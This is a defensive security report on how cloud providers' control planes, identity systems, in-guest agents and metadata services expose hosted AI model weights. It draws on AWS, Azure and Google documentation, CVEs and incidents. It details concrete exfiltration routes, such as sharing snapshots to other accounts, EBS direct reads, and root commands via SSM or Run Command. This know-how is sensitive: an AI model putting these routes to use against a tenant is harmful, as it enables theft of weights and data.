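# The authority of cloud control planes and identity systems over hosted AI workloads

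## Control planes, identities and the three attackers to plan for

Cloud computing means renting processors, storage and networks that a provider owns and runs. The customer sends requests over the internet, and the provider's software carries them out on machines the customer never sees. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Frontier AI companies have partnered with such providers to get access to the newest chips, according to a cloud security brief from the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank.

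A cloud provider runs the control plane, which creates, changes, copies and deletes the customer's machines and disks. It also runs the identity system, which checks who is making each request and decides whether to allow it. Anyone who controls both can copy a disk or give an outsider access to it, and no setting inside the customer's machines will prevent the copying. Whether the copy is readable depends on who controls the encryption keys.

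### One workload, two planes

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. One trillion parameters take up one terabyte at 8 bits each, or two terabytes at 16 bits. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the policy research institute RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes, and assumed that this size makes theft easier to detect or prevent. The assumption holds when the weights cross a network link that the company serving the model monitors, though a terabyte takes only about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. A copy that the cloud provider's storage system makes within its own network never crosses the company's links.

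The company's tenant is its isolated account in the provider's cloud. It contains the weights file in object storage (a service that keeps whole files in containers called buckets), working copies on disks, the accelerator machines that run the model, a cluster scheduler that assigns jobs to those machines, and the encryption keys, which are stored in the provider's key management service.

The provider's services fall into two groups, the control plane and the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules and the control plane creates and distributes those rules. In a cloud, the control plane is the set of management services that create, change, copy and delete resources on request, while the data plane does the everyday work.

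| Part of the workload | Data plane: everyday work | Control plane: management |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in object storage | Read the file from the bucket | Create the bucket, change who may read it |
| Weights on disks | Read and write blocks | Copy the disk, attach it to another machine |
| Accelerator machines | Run the model | Launch, stop or delete a machine |
| Cluster scheduler, if the provider runs it | Start and stop jobs | Create or reconfigure the cluster |
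| Encryption keys | Decrypt with the key | Change who may use the key, delete it |

Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, has its own "control plane", which governs jobs on the cluster, while the provider's control plane governs the machines the cluster runs on.

To launch one machine, AWS's control plane has to find a server with room, allocate network interfaces, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add firewall rules. AWS calls its control planes complicated and says it keeps its data planes simpler for reliability. The complexity of control planes also matters for security, because every service that takes part in a launch needs some authority over the result.

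A principal is any identity that can make a request, whether a person, a program or a service of the provider. In this workload, the principals include the engineers, the role under which the accelerator machines read the bucket, the scheduler, and the provider's storage service when it asks for a key to open a disk. The storage service is easy to forget because nobody at the company logs in as it.

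### A management request from start to finish

AWS's *Putting the pieces together* follows a single request through the Nitro System, the custom hardware and software inside AWS's servers. The request, AttachVolume, connects an existing encrypted disk to a running machine. For example, an engineer could use it to attach the disk holding the terabyte of weights to a different accelerator machine.

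The engineer issues the command from a terminal or a web console. Identity and access management (IAM), the system that establishes who is calling and what the caller may do, must then tie the request to a principal. AWS's *How IAM works* lists several forms of proof, including a password, a long-term access key, temporary credentials that a program obtains by taking on a role, and a sign-in through the customer's own identity provider. Across the industry, the usual short-lived proof is an access token, a small digital document that contains the caller's name, an expiry time and a signature made with the identity system's signing key. A service that receives the token accepts the name if the signature is valid, but this check cannot show whether the engineer made the request.

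IAM then assembles the details of the request: the action, the disk and machine concerned, the principal, and circumstances such as the IP address and the time. A policy engine compares these details with the rules that the tenant has written. In AWS the logic runs like this:

- AWS denies every request that no policy allows.
- An explicit allow lifts that default.
- If the tenant has set an organization policy, a rule set at the top that limits every account below it, the organization policy must allow the request too.
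- An explicit deny in any policy beats every allow.

AWS notes one general exception to the default, which is that the root user's requests for the account's own resources generally succeed. The root user is the identity whose email address and password were used to open the account.

Because the disk is encrypted, the engineer's principal needs both permission to attach it and permission to decrypt with the key that protects it. If a company gives its cluster operators only the attach permission, they can move disks around but cannot read the data on them.

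Once the checks pass, several small control-plane services divide the work. The compute service reserves a device slot on the server. The disk service supplies the data's network location and an encrypted copy of the data key, which encrypts the disk's contents. The key management service decrypts that copy, re-encrypts it to a public key that identifies the server, and sends it on. Only a Nitro Card inside that server has the matching private key, and AWS states that the plaintext data key then stays in the card's volatile memory for as long as the disk is attached and in use. A controller card instructs the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among virtual machines, to assign the device to the engineer's machine, and a new disk appears in the operating system.

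According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the controller card in a Nitro server only listens for authenticated commands from the control plane and never opens a connection itself, so any outbound attempt counts as a sign of a bug or a break-in. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* adds that the card is the only gateway between the server and the control plane, and that it accepts from each control-plane service only the operations that service needs.

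Finally, CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, keeps 90 days of management events in each region without any customer setup, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*. It also records refused calls, which the sample queries in AWS's *How can I get data to assist in troubleshooting IAM permission access* find by searching for access-denied and unauthorized error codes. The controller card separately logs every command, and the control plane collects that log from the server.

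AWS's software performs every one of these steps, including the refusal. A program that AWS calls "AWS enforcement code" checks whether a caller has signed in and has permission. The deny rule a tenant writes is a text document in AWS's systems, and it stops a request only because AWS's code reads it and acts on it. The server does not repeat this check. According to AWS, the server checks which control-plane service is calling, so a command that reached it without passing through the policy engine would not be checked against any customer rule there.

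The encryption key is a partial exception, because the key management service makes a separate check. AWS claims that its mechanisms "cryptographically ensure" that the Nitro System can use a customer's key only after a recent authorization by that customer. This is an obstacle to an attacker who has taken over only the disk service, but a weaker one to an attacker who can fabricate the authorization, because AWS's identity system establishes that the customer gave it. The disk service also supplies the receiving server's public key, so the promise that only the right server can open the data key depends on the disk service identifying the right server. AWS does not describe a separate check that it does so.

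Azure and Google Cloud follow the same order as AWS: identity, policy, execution and record. Their hardware differs, so AWS's claims about its servers apply only to AWS.

### Where each attacker stands

An attacker who wants the terabyte can operate from outside this chain with a customer's credentials, work from inside it, or own it.

The usual case is an outsider who uses stolen customer credentials to act as one of the tenant's own principals. The credential might be an engineer's access key left in published code. RAND cites dozens of AWS administrator keys, belonging to companies and universities, that were found in packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software. It also cites a phishing service that defeats common forms of multifactor authentication and rents for $400 a month. When the thief sends AttachVolume, the chain works as designed. IAM identifies the engineer, the policy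 engine applies the engineer's permissions, and the log records the engineer's name. The tenant's rules therefore restrict the thief as much as they restrict the engineer, so careful permissions have their full effect. They help much less if the stolen key belongs to an administrator who can rewrite them.

An intruder in the control plane is an outsider who holds the provider's signing keys or controls its management services. An intruder with a signing key, such as the Microsoft key that the group Storm-0558 was found to have in 2023, can forge a token for any principal the key covers. The policy engine still enforces explicit denies, but the intruder would sensibly choose a principal with permission to remove them. An intruder who controls a management service behind the policy engine may bypass the tenant's rules entirely. The provider's internal partitioning then limits what the intruder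 can do. AWS, for example, confines each service to the few server commands it needs. Customers cannot easily test how well such partitioning would withstand a determined intruder. RAND describes compromising a credentials authority, the system that issues proofs of identity, as a more common method of attack than breaking the encryption itself, and warns that it can give attackers access well beyond what they had before.

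The attacker can be a member of the provider's staff, an executive, or the provider itself acting under a legal order. This attacker doesn't need to break in, because it already has the source code of the policy engine, the keys that sign firmware updates, and the buildings. AWS says that none of the interfaces open to its operators can reach customer data on a server and that operators cannot get around this. In slides for a conference on confidential computing, AWS (2026) extended the claim to AI accelerators and pointed to service terms that make it a contractual promise. The consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design and, as AWS quotes it, "found no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" AWS's security claims.

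That is good evidence that a curious or bribed technician could not get in, but weaker evidence about the company as a whole. A design review covers the system as it stood at the time, and AWS writes the firmware and hypervisor and can replace both on running servers with signed updates that customers barely notice. Quick updates usually improve security, but they would also let a provider change the design if it decided to or a government ordered it to. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and says companies will find weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home.

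### The RAND security levels

Attackers also differ in money and skill, which are commonly graded on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. The scale drew on interviews with some thirty experts and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can likely stop. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can likely stop amateurs. SL2 covers most opportunistic attempts by professionals, SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. SL5 is for systems that could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for that level, came out in March 2026. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applied the approach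 to research know-how. The levels grade an attacker's resources, which are a poor guide to the access that attacker will gain. Lapsus$, a loose group with teenage members, reached sensitive information at Microsoft and at Okta, which sells identity services. Its main tools included targeted phishing and hijacked phone numbers.

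## List the management calls that reach the weights

Since no setting inside the machines can stop the provider's storage system from copying a disk, a company should list the management calls that reach the weights from outside before it chooses any control. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down every place that holds the terabyte. The bucket and the working disks are obvious. Old backups, machine images and the memory of running machines are easier to forget.
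2. Go through the provider's permission reference, service by service. Mark every action that reads, copies, moves or shares one of those places, or that starts a program on a machine with the weights open.
3. For each action, record what the caller gets, whether the people running the model would notice, and whether encryption at rest (the encryption of data on disks and in buckets) would stop it.
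4. List the principals that hold each permission, then the principals that could take over one of those, and carry on until the list stops growing.
5. Put a dummy file on a spare disk and try each call against it, since permissions interact in ways that are hard to predict from reading them.

For the example workload on AWS, the result looks roughly like this:

| Call | Main AWS permission | What the caller gets | Does the workload notice? | Does encryption at rest stop it? |
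|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bucket | s3:GetObject | The weights file | No | Only if the caller cannot use the key |
| Copy a disk and share the copy | ec2:CreateSnapshot, ec2:ModifySnapshotAttribute | The whole disk, in another account | No | Only if the caller cannot share or replace the key |
| Read a disk copy block by block | ebs:ListSnapshotBlocks, ebs:GetSnapshotBlock | The whole disk, as a download | No | Only if the caller cannot use the key |
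| Move a disk to another machine | ec2:DetachVolume, ec2:AttachVolume | The disk, with the power to alter it | Yes, it loses the disk | Only if the caller cannot use the key |
| Change the startup configuration | ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute | Commands run as root | Yes, the machine has to stop | No |
| Open a serial console | ec2-instance-connect:SendSerialConsoleSSHPublicKey | A login prompt | Barely | No |
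| Start a debugging container | A Kubernetes permission | A program running beside the model server | Barely | No |
| Change or take over a role | iam:CreateAccessKey, lambda:UpdateFunctionCode and others | Another principal's permissions | No | No |
| Grant use of a key | kms:CreateGrant | The power to decrypt | No | It removes the obstacle |

Whether encryption protects the weights usually depends on who makes the call. The storage service decrypts data for any principal allowed to use the key, so encryption at rest protects against someone who steals a drive but does much less against someone with a valid identity. Encryption at rest doesn't stop calls that give access to a running machine, because that machine has already unlocked the disk.

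Azure and Google Cloud offer the same kinds of call under other names, but some work differently. Google Cloud, for example, accepts a new startup script while a machine is running and runs it at the next boot, whereas AWS requires the machine to be stopped first, which would warn the tenant. Azure has shared access signatures, which are web links that include permission to read a file. A tenant on either provider has to rebuild the table from that provider's permission reference.

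### Reading the bucket and copying the disk

Each model server reads the bucket when it starts, so some principal must always have permission to read it. A thief who assumes the servers' role makes the same request the servers make. Anyone who can edit the bucket's access policy can also grant access to an outside account, which can then read the file under its own identity.

On AWS, copying a disk means taking a snapshot, a record of the disk at one moment. According to AWS's *Create Amazon EBS snapshots*, the machine can keep using the disk while AWS makes the copy, which can take several hours. The snapshot leaves out data still in a program's or the operating system's cache, so AWS recommends pausing writes first. This omission matters for a database, but weights don't change after training, so a snapshot of a busy model server still contains a good copy of them.

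The thief then adds another account's 12-digit number to the snapshot's permission list. That account can now create its own disks from the snapshot, and AWS warns that sharing a snapshot gives away all the data on it. None of this traffic crosses the tenant's network, so limits on outbound transfers don't stop it. According to *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, thieves do this because defenders watching for large transfers out of the cloud may not be watching transfers to another account with the same provider. The entry also lists incidents in which intruders backed up cloud machines and moved the backups to separate accounts.

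The size of the weights does little to protect them. Copying one terabyte takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a speed that a provider's internal network can plausibly supply, and about 2.2 hours over a 1-gigabit internet connection. Sharing a snapshot moves no data, because it only edits a permission list. Making the snapshot is the slow part, but a company that backs up its disks every night already has one that a thief could share.

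AWS restricts the sharing of encrypted snapshots. They can't be shared publicly, and those encrypted with the default key that AWS manages can't be shared at all. To share a snapshot encrypted with a customer managed key, which the customer creates and controls, the owner must also share the key. AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot* lists six permissions that the recipient needs on the key, including permission to decrypt.

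A customer managed key gives more protection than the default key, provided that its policy names few principals and few people can edit the policy. By default, every principal in the account can use the default key to encrypt and decrypt, according to AWS's *Control access to EBS direct APIs using IAM*. AWS doesn't allow snapshots encrypted with the default key to be shared, but getting around this is routine. AWS re:Post, the company's support site, describes an automated procedure that creates a customer managed key, copies the snapshot with that key and shares the result. Legitimate administrators need this for backups, and a thief with the same permissions can use it too.

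Withdrawing the share may come too late. In the backup arrangement that AWS describes on its storage blog, the receiving account makes its own encrypted copy of the shared snapshot, and the original owner cannot control that copy once it exists under the receiver's key. The company's best chance is to catch the earlier steps. CloudTrail records a SharedSnapshotCopyInitiated event when someone copies a snapshot that the account has shared, and a SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated event when someone creates a disk from one. AWS also has a setting that blocks public sharing of snapshots throughout a region, but it doesn't block private sharing with a named account.

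AWS also has a "direct" interface, which many administrators will never have used, that lets a program fetch a snapshot's contents without creating a disk. AWS's *Concepts for EBS direct APIs* gives the block size as 512 KiB, so the terabyte would take about 1.9 million reads. A caller with decrypt permission on the key can read encrypted snapshots this way, according to AWS's *Frequently asked questions for EBS direct APIs*. AWS cautions that granting the direct permissions may give access to a user whom the company has denied the ordinary calls for copying snapshots and creating disks. Blocking only those two calls would therefore leave the weights readable. The web console's menus leave out calls that only programs make, which is the reason to work from the permission reference.

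The direct interface returns the data to the caller. If a thief calls it from a laptop abroad, the weights travel at internet speed, but they leave from AWS's interface, so they also bypass the company's own outbound limits.

### Getting onto the machine

A thief can also take the disk itself by detaching it from a model server. The server then loses its files, so somebody should notice, but moving disks is ordinary maintenance. When nobody can log in to a Linux machine to repair its settings, AWS re:Post's *How do I access the EC2 Serial Console* directs the engineer to stop the machine, correct the settings from a second "rescue" machine, and start the first one again. The person doing the repair can therefore change the disk as well as read it, and could add a login of their own before returning it.

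Disabling the master encryption key after such a theft doesn't cut off a disk already in use. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, a machine with the disk attached can keep reading and writing to it, because the server hardware has the data key and no longer needs the master key. AWS removes the data key from the hardware only when the disk is detached, and the disk then cannot be attached anywhere until someone re-enables the master key. So the company has to detach the stolen disk as well as disable the key, and it should expect its own model servers to fail at their next restart if they depend on the same key.

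Startup configuration is the next route. AWS lets a machine's owner supply a script, called user data, that runs when the machine first starts. AWS says these scripts run as root, the Linux account with unlimited powers. The *modify-instance-attribute* call changes the script, but the machine must be stopped before the change can take effect, according to AWS re:Post's *How do I use user data to automatically run a script*. Stopping a single server is fairly noticeable. A change across a large fleet can be less so, because a company that replaces its servers automatically might run an altered script on every new machine without stopping any old one.

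By default, user data runs only at first launch, which gives no protection either, because whoever writes it can set it to run at every restart. AWS re:Post also mentions that any machine's user data can be viewed, so every principal with permission to view it can read a password or access key in a startup script.

A serial console is a text connection to a machine that works as though someone had plugged in a keyboard and monitor. Engineers use it when networking has failed. AWS's *EC2 Serial Console for instances* says that access is off by default and that a session survives a reboot. AWS's *Configure access to the EC2 Serial Console* says that the machine's firewall rules do not apply, because the connection lies outside the tenant's network. Logging in to a Linux machine through the console still requires an account with a password. Leaving such accounts out of a fleet's images makes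 this route harder to use, but it also hinders the company's own engineers when they need the console.

Enabling the serial console for an AWS account permits its use on every machine there, according to AWS's news blog, though administrators can narrow the permission with IAM policies that name particular machines or tags. The opening call, *SendSerialConsoleSSHPublicKey*, fails if the account has the console disabled, and AWS allows one session per machine at a time. After the caller has pushed a login key to the machine, the IAM policies that governed the push no longer apply to the connection, according to AWS's *Connect to the EC2 Serial Console*. Removing an engineer's permission during a session therefore doesn't end it.

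A serial line is far too slow to carry a terabyte of weights, but a thief can use it to run commands on a machine that has the weights open. On Linux, the console can also trigger a crash dump, a file containing the contents of the machine's memory, which may include encryption keys. AWS suggests encrypting files inside the operating system so that the storage service handles only ciphertext. This makes a stolen snapshot useless as long as the key is nowhere on the disk, but a crash dump could put it there.

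If a Kubernetes cluster runs the model, engineers with the right permission can add a temporary container to a running group of containers to inspect a program whose own container has no diagnostic tools. The new container shares the program's network connection and, if the engineer asks for it, can see the program's processes. A related command starts a container on the machine itself with the machine's filesystem attached. In both cases, the weights are already decrypted and the model server keeps running. Kubernetes controls these actions with its own permission system, separate from the provider's IAM, so an inventory that covers only IAM will miss them. Many clusters map cloud roles to Kubernetes permissions, and the company has to follow those mappings as part of step 4.

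The provider's in-guest agents, which run commands inside a machine on request, also belong on the list and need their own controls.

### How callers gain permissions they were never given

Step 4 takes the longest, but an intrusion that began on 28 November 2025 is a good reason not to skip it. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes how an attacker broke into an AWS customer's account. Brucato and Clark work for Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such attacks. Their sequence of events deserves more weight than their inferences about the attacker's identity or goals, because it rests largely on recorded calls and on scripts that the attacker left behind.

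The attacker searched for storage buckets with names typical of AI tools and found working credentials in public ones that held reference documents for AI models. The credentials belonged to a user with read-only access to much of the account, limited rights on Bedrock (AWS's service for calling hosted models), and permission to edit code in Lambda, a service that runs small programs on request.

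This identity had limited, read-only access, but that is enough to copy model weights. The attacker used the identity to look through ten or more services, including the key management service, and to list custom models and training jobs.

Next the attacker tried and failed to take on roles with names such as "sysadmin". Permission to edit Lambda code turned out to be enough, because one existing function ran under a role with administrative powers, and anyone who could change the function's code could use that role. The attacker rewrote the function three times. An early attempt targeted a user called adminGH, who was not an administrator, and a later one created new access keys for a user who was. Getting from stolen credentials to a working administrator's key took eight minutes. A list of the account's administrators would have left out the original user, who had no administrative rights.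 Identifying that user as a risk would have required checking who could gain an administrator's access.

The attacker went on to use 19 principals, made up of 14 sessions under six roles plus five users, one of them newly created as a back door. Using so many identities made the activity harder to follow, and the attacker could have gotten back in with any one of them. The attacker failed to assume a role called EKS-access, a name that suggests AWS's managed Kubernetes service, or to reach the management account at the top of the customer's organization.

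The attacker used administrator privileges to collect stored secrets, logs, program code and files from buckets. On Bedrock, the attacker checked that the customer had not switched on logging of model use, then called nine models at the customer's expense. The attacker next tried five times to launch one of AWS's larger Nvidia machines, but AWS had none available. A smaller one, at $32.77 an hour, did launch and ran for five minutes before the attacker shut it down. The setup script for such machines would have opened a programming environment to the public internet, which would have given the attacker access even after the stolen credentials stopped working. The script also contained a line to fetch a model checkpoint (a saved copy of weights) from a bucket, if one existed.

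Brucato and Clark do not report that any weights left the account. The log contained a SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated event, which they mention alongside the machine's two-terabyte disk, but they do not say what was in the snapshot. If the terabyte in the example had been in this account, anyone with an administrator's key could have opened the bucket and rewritten most of the rules around it.

A grant is a permission attached to an encryption key that lets a named principal use it, so an engineer who can create grants freely can also let someone else decrypt data without changing the key's main policy. AWS advises against giving unrestricted permission to create grants, but its own services create them routinely, for instance when they attach an encrypted disk. It offers a condition that permits a grant only when an AWS service creates it on the user's behalf, which keeps disk attachment working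 and blocks other grants.

### Paths that only the provider has

The tenant writes the rules that govern every call listed so far, so the inventory also shows what an intruder with forged tokens could reach. The provider can also reach the weights through the host's software, internal tools, support sessions for diagnosing faults, and its authority over the account itself. No permission in the tenant's account governs these routes.

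The host software is the most direct route to the weights. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that in conventional virtualization the hypervisor can read and write a virtual machine's memory and registers, pause the machine and take a snapshot of it. Disk encryption doesn't protect against anyone who extracts the keys from that memory. AWS says that it has closed this route to its own operators. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory so that the hypervisor can't read its contents. The hypervisor can still refuse to run the machine or shut it down at any moment, and the customer still has to trust AMD and whoever has physical possession of the server.

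Internal tools are harder to learn about, because customers usually hear of them only after an accident. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google operators used an internal tool in early 2023 to set up a private cloud, a group of servers running VMware's virtualization software, for the Australian pension fund UniSuper. They left one parameter blank, so the system set a fixed term of one year, and Google's software deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning, because Google sends one only when the customer has requested the deletion. Google had already retired the tool in late 2023, but the expiry date stayed in the system.

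Early reports made the loss sound larger than Google's later account does. UniSuper first said it had lost both its primary and secondary infrastructure. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reports that, a week into the outage, a joint statement attributed the deletion to a mistake in setting up the private cloud. Google says the deletion removed one of UniSuper's several private clouds, which spanned two zones of a single region, and did not affect the fund's account or stored backups. That fits UniSuper's first description if the fund ran its main and standby systems inside that one private cloud, though Google does not say so. Nobody stole anything, so the case is evidence only about deletion. It shows that Google's staff could put an expiry date on a customer's servers without the customer knowing.

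A provider can also suspend an account, as Google Cloud did on 19 May 2026 to the production account of Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses. In Railway's *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) call the suspension a mistake and say it was part of an automated action affecting many customers. Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage.

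Google restored Railway's access within twenty minutes of the first alarms, but the machines remained stopped and the disks unavailable. The last disk came back almost an hour and a half after the account did, and the machines only began to recover at 01:30 the next morning, about three hours after the suspension. Railway's own servers and its machines at AWS kept running, but customers lost access to them because the service that routed traffic ran on Google Cloud. An AI company that serves its model from several clouds but keeps its keys or its scheduler in one of them could fail in the same way.

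Keeping a second copy of the weights with another provider protects against both deletion and suspension. UniSuper recovered partly because it had backups outside the deleted private cloud and used third-party backup software. A second copy also adds another bucket, identity system and set of administrators, and the company has to repeat the same five steps for each.

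## Remove or restrict the agents that run commands inside the machine

An in-guest agent is a program from the cloud provider that runs inside a customer's virtual machine and carries out instructions from the control plane. Providers install agents for tasks that have to happen inside the machine, such as setting it up, patching it, collecting performance data, and letting an administrator back in after a lost password. The main agents run as root on Linux, so on a model server they can read the weights the machine has decrypted, even if a firewall blocks every login.

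### How a command reaches the machine

Azure's main agent is the VM Agent, known on Linux as the Linux Agent. According to Microsoft, all the Linux distributors it endorses build the agent into their images. The agent updates itself by default.

An engineer who wants to check the free disk space on a model server can send a short script to Azure's management interface with a feature called Run Command. Azure checks that the engineer's principal has permission, then passes the instruction on as part of the machine's "goal state", the configuration the machine is meant to have. Microsoft's *Azure Linux VM provisioning* says that the agent continually looks for a new goal state. The agent fetches the script, saves it in a folder on the machine and runs it as root. Azure then returns the output to the engineer, who never logged in to the machine and needed no account on it.

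The older form of Run Command runs a single script for up to 90 minutes and returns at most 4 KB of output, according to Microsoft. The newer "managed" form creates a lasting object attached to the machine, can run several scripts in parallel, and can save its output to the customer's storage. The 4 KB limit makes the older form's output impractical for copying a terabyte of weights, but a script with root privileges can upload the weights file directly. Unlike a shared snapshot, that upload leaves through the machine's own network connection, so limits on outbound traffic can stop it.

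Azure also uses the agent to install extensions, which are small programs for jobs such as monitoring, backup and antivirus scanning. One extension can add a user account and a login key to a Linux machine from outside, as a Microsoft example shows.

AWS's equivalent is the Systems Manager Agent, or SSM Agent, which runs scripts on request and opens interactive sessions. AWS's *Restricting access to root-level commands through SSM Agent* states that any principal with permission to send the agent commands has root permissions on the machine. Security Café's *AWS ssm:SendCommand or network agnostic built-in RCE as root* (2023) says that sending commands this way requires a running agent, a network path between the machine and the Systems Manager service, and a role that lets the machine talk to that service. The first two are in place by default on most common images. A company can block this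 access by removing any one of the three.

Google Cloud's guest agent reads the machine's metadata, a list of settings that the control plane stores, and creates administrator accounts for the login keys it finds there. Anyone who can edit the metadata can therefore add a key, but they still need a network path to the machine's login port to use it. The same software package also runs startup scripts.

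| Provider | Agent | Permissions that control it | What the caller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | VM Agent | Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommand/action, .../runCommands/write, .../extensions/write | Commands as root, or a new login |
| AWS | SSM Agent | ssm:SendCommand, ssm:StartSession | Commands as root, or an interactive session |
| Google Cloud | Guest agent | compute.instances.setMetadata, compute.projects.setCommonInstanceMetadata | A new login, or a script at the next boot |

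### Intruders who used Run Command

Intruders have used these features without exploiting any flaw in them. *Azure Run Command for Dummies* (Bataille, Vejlby and colleagues) describes intrusions investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Suspected Russian intruders targeted managed service providers, which run IT for other companies, to get into their customers' cloud accounts, then used Run Command to get inside the virtual machines. The scripts that Mandiant recovered checked for antivirus software and counted the users on the network, then downloaded and ran further code. One copied the database where a Windows network stores its password hashes. These individual investigations show that state-grade intruders have used the technique, but not how common it is.

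Azure's Virtual Machine Contributor role doesn't let its holder log in to machines, but it includes Run Command, which gives root access. An inventory of who can log in would miss people with this role.

Bataille and colleagues tested a default Azure setup and found that its activity log recorded who used Run Command, on which machine and from which address, but not the script. On Linux, the script and its output stay in a folder under /var/lib/waagent. An intruder with root privileges could delete that folder, so a company that keeps the agent should copy new files from it to another system as they appear.

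The managed form needs separate monitoring because intruders can use it to avoid alarms that watch only for the older form. Elastic, a security software company, wrote the detection rule *Azure VM Managed Run Command Created or Updated with Unusual Principal* for this reason.

### Flaws in the agents

An agent can also give root access to someone who was never allowed to use it. The best-known example dates from 2021 and involves Open Management Infrastructure (OMI), a program that Azure installed on Linux machines when customers turned on services such as log collection. *OMIGOD*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports four flaws in OMI, all of which let an attacker become root.

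The worst flaw was a simple mistake. OMI started each connection with the user number 0, which on Linux means root, and replaced it with the real number during the password check. It refused requests with a wrong password, but a request with no password field skipped the check and ran as root. *Critical Vulnerabilities in Azure OMI Agents* (2021), an advisory from CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, gave the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

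Wiz found that over 65% of the Azure customers it sampled were exposed to the flaws. Wiz sells cloud security tools and chose its own sample, so the share across all of Azure could be different. Most Azure services that used OMI kept its network port closed, which made the exposure less serious because the flaws then helped only an attacker who already had some access to the machine.

The response was slow for a bug this simple. Wiz reported the flaws on 1 June 2021, and a fix appeared in OMI's public code on 12 August. Microsoft didn't release the official patch until 8 September, so for almost four weeks anyone could read the fix and work out the attack. Customers could not easily find out which of their machines ran OMI, because the Azure portal didn't mention it. Botnets scanned for exposed machines and attacked them after the disclosure, according to eSecurity Planet's *Attackers Exploit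 OMIGOD Flaw in Azure Despite Microsoft Fixes*.

Researchers have kept finding flaws in agents since. In April 2025, The Hacker News' *Amazon EC2 SSM Agent Flaw* (2025) reported an already patched flaw that the security firm Cymulate had found in SSM Agent. Cymulate's *Path Traversal Vulnerability in AWS SSM Agent's Plugin ID Validation* explains that the agent used a name from the command document as a folder name without checking it properly, so a crafted name could make it run scripts as root in unintended locations.

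The 2026 flaws in Azure's extensions include one in the Linux diagnostic extension (STAR Labs, *Azure Linux Virtual Machines*, 2026), one in the SSH login extension (GCVE, *CVE-2026-26148*, 2026), and one in Azure Monitor Agent (CIRCL, *CVE-2026-32168*, 2026). An attacker needs some access to the machine to use any of them, and neither STAR Labs nor CIRCL lists any known exploitation.

Three more from August and September 2026 matter more here, because each one undid a restriction that a careful tenant might have relied on instead of removing the agent:

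- Microsoft's *CVE-2026-47299 Azure Monitor Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, published on 11 August, concerns tenants who allow only approved extensions. In certain hardened setups, an extension approved only for monitoring could have run commands with elevated privileges. Exploiting it required high privileges to begin with, and Microsoft knew of no attacks.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-81849* (2026), published on 28 August, concerns tenants who let a user send SSM Agent only one kind of command, which downloads files. Crafted file names in the source bucket could make the agent write files anywhere on the machine as root. AWS offered no workaround other than upgrading.
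- AWS's *CVE-2026-89049* (2026), published on 10 September, concerns users who may forward network connections through a machine. SSM Agent blocks certain destinations, but a user could get past the block by writing a forbidden address in an equivalent form.

Version 3.3.4515.0 fixed the August SSM Agent flaw, and version 3.3.4851.0 fixed the September one. A company that upgraded promptly in August was therefore still vulnerable to the September flaw.

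The forbidden addresses in the September flaw included the machine's metadata service, which provides temporary credentials for the role that the model servers use to read the weights bucket. Someone allowed only to forward connections could have taken those credentials and, depending on the bucket's policy, downloaded the terabyte of weights from elsewhere.

### Weaknesses in the metadata services

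A metadata service is a web address, reachable only from inside the machine, that gives software credentials and information about the machine. Azure has a second such service, WireServer, which the platform uses for its own setup work. Until recently, any program that could reach these services could request their contents, and firewall rules inside the machine were the main safeguard for WireServer.

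*"WireServing" Up Credentials* (McClendon, McNamara and Paullus, 2024) describes an attack on Azure's managed Kubernetes service. On clusters with a particular combination of network settings, an attacker who could run commands in one container, even without root privileges, could reach WireServer and an undocumented companion service. Together these supplied the encrypted setup script for the underlying machine and the key to decrypt it. The script contained a token that new machines use to join the cluster. With the token, the attacker could obtain a certificate in the name of each machine in turn and read the secrets of every program running on the cluster. If one of those secrets were a credential for the weights bucket, an attacker could steal the model through a flaw in an unrelated web service on the same cluster.

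The method built on research by the security firm CyberCX, published in May 2023. Microsoft has fixed the problem. McClendon and colleagues say that network rules allowing each container to reach only the services it needs would have prevented the attack. Google had faced a similar attack on its Kubernetes service in 2018. Since January 2021, new clusters on that service have by default required a machine to present proof from a virtual security chip, which is much harder to steal than a token.

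Microsoft's broader answer is the Metadata Security Protocol, which it announced as generally available on 19 November 2025 (Shaik, 2025, *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*). Azure sets up a shared secret with a new program inside the machine, the Guest Proxy Agent. The proxy intercepts each request to either metadata service, identifies the program that sent it, checks that program against a list and adds a signature. Microsoft says the services then refuse unsigned requests, so a program that bypasses the proxy gets no data from them. Shaik recommends starting in audit mode, which records who uses the services, and enforcing the list once it is complete.

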